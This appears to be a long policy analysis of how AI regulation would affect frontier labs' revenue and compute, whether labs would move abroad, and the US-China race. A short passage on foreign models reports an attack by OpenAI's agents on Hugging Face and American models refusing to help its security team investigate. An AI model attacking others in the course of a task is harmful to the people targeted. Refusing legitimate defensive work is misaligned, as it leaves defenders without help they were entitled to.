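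A one-time loss also matters much less than a lasting fall in growth, because it delays later milestones only by the time the lab needs to regrow its compute. If compute grows threefold a year, a rule that permanently removes 5% of revenue and compute causes a delay of about 17 days. The delay is about 74 days for a 20% loss and seven and a half months for a 50% loss.

By the earlier estimates, a lab with 20% fewer customers that moved the freed chips to research would save 9 to 26 days in each year of software progress. The rule could therefore put the lab slightly ahead for the first two years, before the lost investment set it back by more. A government that looked only at the first year might conclude that its rule had sped up development.

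The effect of a release licence would depend on how long the review took. Suppose a licence delayed every new model by three months and revenue depended entirely on the best model on sale. Revenue would follow the same path three months late, which at threefold annual growth would make it 24% lower at any given date. After the lag of a couple of years, compute would also run three months behind, so milestones would come about three months late. If those later models then waited three months for their own licences, their revenue would arrive six months late, and so on. This is an upper limit, because revenue from existing models would keep growing in the meantime.

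### What happened in other industries?

Economists have studied how much companies innovate when the market for their products grows or shrinks. The best evidence comes from medicines, where the number of patients changes for reasons unrelated to research.

*Market Size in Innovation*, by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), used the ageing of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for drugs that young people take shrank. Across more than 30 categories of drugs between 1970 and 2000, when the potential market for a category grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%.

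Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. Using sales data from several countries, they found that when expected revenue rose by 1%, there were 0.23% more new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. On average, it took $2.5 billion of additional revenue to produce one more such drug.

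A 20% loss of market would reduce innovation by about 5% using Dubois and colleagues' estimate, and by almost 60% using Acemoglu and Linn's. Acemoglu and Linn's figure comes from gradual changes in population, though, and probably doesn't hold for a sudden loss of that size. They also measure the number of potential users in one country, which is a rough substitute for the worldwide revenue that drug companies care about, so a 1% rise in users may go with a larger rise in revenue. Dubois and colleagues measure revenue directly, which makes their estimate the better guide to what a lab would do after losing sales.

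We can't infer much about total research spending from either study, because both compare categories of drugs. When one category becomes more profitable, a company can move scientists to it from another. Similarly, if a government banned AI in one sector, such as therapy chatbots, labs would put more effort into coding tools, much as OpenAI did when it closed Sora. A general-purpose model would still be worth training, because it serves every other sector.

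The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, provides evidence of how regulation affects investment. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to nearly every company that handled Europeans' personal data. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to American companies, the number of deals European companies made each week fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

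These effects are large and appeared within months, which supports the view that investment reacts to regulation faster than sales do. But the study covers only the first few months. It also compares Europe with the United States, so any money that moved from Europe to America counts twice in the measured gap, as a European loss and an American gain. The worldwide fall in investment would then be smaller than that gap.

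Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law reduces app use by about a third in the long run.

The GDPR results probably exaggerate what a deployment-targeted rule would do to frontier labs. Most app developers are small, and a modest compliance bill can exceed what an app earns, but the same bill is trivial for Anthropic. Developers also could not predict which apps would succeed, so when they launched fewer apps, fewer succeeded. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and none of them would give up because of an identity check. The results are a better guide to the effect on start-ups that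 build products on frontier models. If half as many of these companies started, labs would sell less to them but keep most of their existing customers.

An AI company could also change its plans much faster than a drug company, except for chips it has already ordered. A new medicine may take ten years to reach patients, and patents protect its sales for years afterwards, whereas a frontier model takes months to build and earns most of its money before a better one replaces it.

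### When a restriction makes labs richer

Some rules would raise a lab's revenue. In Larsen and Dean's example budget, their limit on research compute raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If customers bought all of it at current prices, revenue would be 2.7 times as high. Prices would fall, but Anthropic says that demand has exceeded its capacity, so revenue would probably rise a lot. Costs would also fall relative to revenue. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls research the main reason that AI companies aren't yet profitable.

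A training-targeted rule could therefore make labs more attractive to investors for a few years, which would weaken the rule. Under the 15% cap, a lab whose total compute tripled each year would regain its old amount of research compute in about 16 months, or in 13 months if extra revenue raised growth to fourfold. This speedup would be possible only if suppliers had the chips to sell, and only until customers noticed that models were improving more slowly. A regulator could prevent it by capping the amount of research compute instead of its share of the total.

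Release licences could protect the profits of companies that already have models on the market. The earlier example, in which a 21-day wait cost a lab $230 million, assumed that the lab's model would still be replaced on the usual date. If every company has to wait 21 days, the replacement also comes 21 days late, so the lab's model has its full nine months on sale and the lab receives the same money slightly later.

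Evidence from 2026 suggests that a lab's revenue depends a lot on how its models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company and attributes partly to a period when its models were relatively weak in practice. A licence that held all companies back equally wouldn't cause this kind of loss, but one that stopped a single company for months could. The money would then go to its competitors, who would spend it on their own research.

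By limiting a model to approved customers, a licence would also make it much harder for smaller competitors to copy the leaders by distillation (training on the outputs of their models). According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from conversations with Claude, and training on such data may reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. Less copying would slow followers and let the leader charge high prices for longer, leaving it with at least as much money for its next model.

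Some people argue that AI progress has never depended much on selling the strongest systems. Chips became cheaper mainly because of general progress in semiconductors and demand for graphics processors for video games. Better algorithms came from hiring talented researchers and giving them compute. Google funded its AI lab DeepMind for years as a long-term investment, and much of its return came from narrower systems, such as speech synthesis.

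Anthropic's accounts show how quickly this argument has weakened for labs that depend on selling models. It held in 2023, when investors paid for nearly everything, but Anthropic now needs revenue to meet commitments of more than $895 billion. The argument still applies to Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., more than four times Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on compute. Most of Alphabet's investment pays for search, cloud services and other products besides frontier models, and the company had large profits before it sold any chatbot. A rule that greatly reduced AI sales would slow Anthropic and OpenAI long before it slowed Google. If Google was at or near the frontier when the other labs ran short of money, the most capable systems might arrive almost on time, from fewer companies.

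## Would development move to other countries?

A lab might move abroad to escape a rule it finds too burdensome. Moving wouldn't help much against a rule on deployment, which would apply wherever the customers are. If the US required a licence to release a model, Anthropic would still need one to sell to Americans after moving to Dubai. Similarly, OpenAI had to satisfy Italy's data protection authority in 2023 before Italians could use ChatGPT again.

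A training-targeted rule has to cover data centres, companies or chips, and a lab may be able to escape it by moving.

| What the rule covers | How a lab could escape by moving | What else the government would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to people in the country | It couldn't, unless it gave up the market | Foreign websites and downloadable models |
| Data centres in the country | Train on rented or new computers abroad | What domestic companies do with foreign chips |
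| Companies based in the country | Move its headquarters, or sell its models and methods to a foreign company | Ownership, staff, and transfers of model weights and code |
| Chips that use the country's technology | Find chips made without that technology | Smuggling and remote rental |

The United States could make a training rule harder to escape than other countries could, because American companies design most advanced AI chips and US export controls apply to those chips abroad. The November rule on rented chips requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A similar rule could cover American labs that train abroad. The government can also restrict people. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. A lab could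 more easily escape a British or German training cap, which would lack these controls.

### What a lab would need abroad

A lab would need a data centre with enough power, which would probably take the longest to get. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a typical large project takes from approval to running chips.

| Country | Months from approval to operation |
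|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians that exclude the time developers spend finding land and getting planning permission, and the figure for the Emirates also excludes delays from the war with Iran. Projects vary a lot. OpenAI had the first phase of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying land to open a smaller one in Mumbai.

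How soon a data centre is ready matters more than the cost of building in a particular country, because chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere. In the same model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million. A lab would therefore lose little by using a foreign site that was ready just as soon.

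A lab could avoid the wait by renting chips that are already running abroad, but there aren't many. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, which leaves about 11% for all other countries. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's total at the end of 2025. So those other countries together had roughly enough for one leading lab, and other customers were already using it.

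Staff would be easier to move, and might not need to move at all if they could use foreign chips from home. Pay and access to compute attract researchers to American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If the chips and the money went abroad, some researchers would probably follow.

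Lack of capital is the least likely obstacle to moving, since the Gulf states are offering AI developers both money and energy. But a lab that left would still owe the minimum payments on its existing contracts, which total hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest labs.

Suppose a lab responded to a 15% cap on research compute in January 2027 by building a data center in the Emirates. Its new chips would start running in about November 2028. If the cap had slowed its software progress to 52% of full speed, the lab would have lost about ten and a half months of progress by then. A new foreign site therefore does little to weaken an emergency rule that lasts a year or two, but could seriously weaken one that lasts five.

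### What happened when computing moved

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021 is the best-measured case of computing leaving a country. Miners earn coins by running specialised computers on a simple repeated calculation. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share of the world's mining at 44% in May 2021 and zero in July. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. The network's total computing power fell by 38% in June but recovered fully by about December.

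The ban therefore reduced world mining for roughly half a year, after which most of it continued in other countries. Some of the mining may never have left China. By September, miners there had about 22% of the world total again, and many of them were working covertly.

AI training would relocate more slowly than cryptocurrency mining did. Mining machines work more or less independently, so a miner can put them in a shipping container and plug them in wherever power is cheap. A large training run needs many thousands of chips with fast connections between them, in a building designed to power and cool them. Many Chinese miners also moved to the United States, which had room for them. If the United States itself imposed the rule, no other country would have comparable room for its labs.

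But AI companies have already moved training abroad without moving anything else. After the United States cracked down on chip smuggling into China in late 2025, Chinese developers increasingly rented Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries, which was legal. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute this way. According to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information, these data centres were vital to training Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which came out in July 2026.

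The US government took months to respond. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented these chips. The new licensing rule followed in November, four months after Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. An American training cap that covered only domestic data centres would leave the same gap, though it would involve far fewer chips than the leading American labs use.

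Restrictions on data centres within the United States could also move construction instead of stopping it. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

A developer that loses a vote can look for a site in the next county or another state. It loses the time it spent on the first site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay to a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $178 million, less than 2% of the data centre's lifetime value. That is probably too little to drive a developer abroad. If restrictions spread until the typical American project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth in their ranking of ten countries, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and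 India.

The votes could slow AI progress if sites with power are the bottleneck, because each rejection would then delay the use of some chips. If chips are the bottleneck, those meant for a rejected site can go to another. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", which suggests that the votes could have some effect.

### How far ahead are American labs?

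American labs are probably between three months and a year ahead of Chinese ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months. The AI Futures Project estimated four to eight months in August. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers put it at about three to six months in internal discussions in October.

The gap in compute is much larger. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much as China. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) puts it at ten. The figures differ partly because nobody knows exactly how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled or rented.

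Spending on data centres suggests this gap won't close soon. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than the compute gap would suggest, partly because American companies use only a fraction of their compute for training frontier models. So a Chinese lab can get fairly near the frontier by concentrating its smaller stock of chips on one good model. Chinese labs also learn a lot from American models. RAND argues that having less compute instead limits how widely China can deploy AI and how many approaches it can try at once.

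### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Many opponents of a slowdown think China would use it to take the lead. Parrack assumes that slowing down would make AI safer and asks whether it would harm American national security. The slowdown would be something like a cap on research compute, with companies still free to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the risk to national security looks acceptable because America's real advantage is its lead of several years in compute, not its lead of a few months in models.

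The argument has four parts.

- **Fewer accidents.** Racing has already cost OpenAI weeks to months in failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks to cost no speed overall.
- **Better security.** If China can steal a model's weights or copy its algorithms, the American lead could disappear overnight. A slower pace would give labs time to protect it.
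- **Faster research.** A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The lab could therefore match China's speed with a fraction of its compute and spend the rest on safety.
- **More AI workers.** If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them, in the economy and if necessary in the military.

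The estimate of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar figure, about 1.76, if the lab has more compute but the same research labour, and a higher one if the extra compute also runs AI researchers.

Parrack also calculates that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. This assumes the United States starts with nine units of compute to China's one, so it would keep 8.5 units after using half a unit for research, and China would keep half a unit. If three American labs each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would still be 15.

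Parrack considers three objections, and they differ in how much they threaten the argument.

**China might pool its compute when the United States can't.** The figure of 3.5 compares individual labs, and it is lower than nine partly because many American companies share their country's chips. By the estimates above, if China put all its chips into one project, that project would have about as much compute as OpenAI, and the American advantage in research speed over it would mostly disappear. But the Chinese government would have to take the chips from every other company and cloud service, and combine Huawei and Nvidia hardware spread across many sites. The American advantage in deployment would grow, since China would have almost no chips left to run AI.

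**Export controls might fail.** SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). That is about seven times the capacity OpenAI was running in Abilene at the end of 2025.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects the compute gap under two American policies. In one, the Trump administration makes deals that let Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The table extends these projections with Parrack's estimates, assuming that the leading lab's advantage changes in proportion to the national advantage.

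| Situation | National compute advantage | Leading American lab's compute advantage | Its research speed compared with a Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate for 2026 | 9 times | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 2030, deals, and China makes many more chips | 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2030, deals, and Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 5 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 2030, strict controls, and China makes many more chips | 5 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
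| 2030, strict controls, and Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 17 times | 6.6 times | 2.6 times |

In the worst case, the United States would have almost no room to slow down by 2030. The objection is therefore serious for a long slowdown, but not for one that starts in 2027. Even in Rhodium's scenario of deals with China, the gap between the two countries peaks at seven times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects the best American chips to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

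Some people think export controls are necessary for a slowdown. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many tech hawks believe the United States can pace its own development only if it also slows China down. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 in which American leadership depends on tighter export controls and on stopping Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's move to its own chips. If Huang is right, strict controls would make a short slowdown easier to sustain but a long one harder.

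**China might take the lead, and the United States might never get it back.** Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, makes this case in the *Washington Post*. During the Cold War, the United States could close a missile gap by building more missiles. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, says in the article that AI may differ because better AI builds better AI, so the leading country could keep pulling further ahead.

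Whether this would happen depends on how much a better model speeds up research. If an American lab would work 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab with equally good models, a Chinese lab that has pulled ahead can stay ahead only if its better models make it more than 1.9 times as productive as it would be with the American lab's models. In Gan's takeoff model, research productivity rises tenfold in 18 months. At a steady growth rate, a 1.9-fold advantage would equal about five months of progress. The United States could therefore overcome a two-month Chinese lead during takeoff, but might not overcome an eight-month lead. Before takeoff, when AI speeds up research much less, it could overcome a longer Chinese lead.

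### Would slower American labs slow China too?

Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, contrary to the assumption made so far. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, copy published methods, and learn what is possible from competitors' successes. According to the AI Futures Project, one benefit of slowing American labs is that Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal.

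One estimate is that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, although the lead is only four to eight months. That implies that Chinese labs, without new American work to learn from, would advance at between one third and two thirds of the speed that American labs do now. Parrack's estimate is similar. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, a Chinese lab working alone would advance at about 53% of American speed and need about 11 months to close a six-month gap. Both estimates rest on judgement, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

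Researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could widen to nine months if distilling American models became impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

Distillation and copying are better for catching up with leading labs than for overtaking them. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and the method gets less effective as the copy gets smaller. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. A model with nearly as many active parameters that trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. A lab that reaches the frontier this way then has to make its own discoveries, with less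 compute than its rivals.

Some spillovers don't depend on access to a model. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. American labs also read Chinese papers and use some of DeepSeek's techniques, so slower progress in China might slow American labs a little.

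The essay *America First* goes furthest, suggesting that the United States might be able to slow progress worldwide without a treaty. It describes this as speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a slower American frontier would delay Chinese models by weeks or by most of a year.

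China's government showed no sign of wanting to join a slowdown when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for one in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". In his essay calling for the slowdown, Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so Beijing was responding to a proposal that presented China as the threat. Its reaction doesn't show that it would refuse a deal on equal terms, but it also doesn't support the AI Futures Project's suggestion that China might voluntarily slow down if the United States did.

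President Trump also rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that individual companies or countries would struggle to maintain restrictions until the United States, China and the major labs negotiated together.

### When customers switch to foreign models

A release ban in the United States would send some customers to foreign models, especially those they can download. In 2026, these models were close alternatives to American ones. Kimi K3 came out 15 days after Anthropic restored Fable 5. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third at launch on a leading index of capability, behind two American models. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the most advanced American models refused to help, so its security team installed GLM-5.2, a Chinese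 model, on its own machines.

A government can apply a release rule to foreign companies that sell in its market, but it can't easily withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Identity checks also don't cover people who run a model on their own computer. A strict rule on American models could therefore shift the riskiest users to models with no checks.

Chinese labs wouldn't earn as much from this as American labs lost. Customers who run a downloadable model pay whoever owns the computers, often an American company. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The revenue Chinese labs did earn would help them less than it would help an American lab, because export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy. Brookings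 notes that Chinese start-ups are short of capital as well as chips, so extra revenue would still help them somewhat.

A release ban would also keep Chinese labs from copying the newest American models, so it would probably widen the American lead for a year or two, even as Chinese models gained users.

### The effect on the world frontier

To compare the rules, suppose American labs are one year from some milestone at full speed and a Chinese lab is six months behind. A 15% cap on research compute slows American labs to 52% of full speed. The Chinese lab can match the Americans' full speed while it has better models to copy, but only 53% of that speed once it reaches the frontier. The release ban widens the gap to the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers expected.

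| Rule | American labs reach the milestone | The Chinese lab reaches it | Delay to the world frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | None |
| American release ban | Month 12, or slightly earlier | Month 21 | None |
| American training cap | Month 23 | Month 23 | About 11 months |
| The same cap in both countries | Month 23 | Month 35 | About 11 months |

Under an American cap, the Chinese lab catches up after about a year and then has nobody to copy. The milestone still arrives about 11 months late, but the United States loses its whole lead. If the Chinese lab could work at two thirds of American speed without copying, it would reach the milestone in month 21, about nine months late. The example ignores the possibility that a larger advantage from AI research agents could let either country pull ahead. American labs would gain little by building abroad, because a new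 site in the Emirates would not open until about month 22.

A complete American halt would delay the world frontier longer, to about month 29, but the Chinese lab would reach the milestone first. The AI Futures Project expects that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, so it thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so.

A cap in both countries causes no more delay than the same cap in the United States alone. But neither country loses ground by keeping a shared cap, so both governments can tighten it or keep it in place longer. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

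An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover relocation more thoroughly than a national rule, because labs in both countries would have a reason to move to a third one. Only 11% of compute is outside the two countries, which is too little to support several frontier labs today, but a ten-year agreement would give other countries time to build much more. A long agreement would also build up an overhang of chips, so the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a threat by each side to destroy the other's compute if the deal breaks down.
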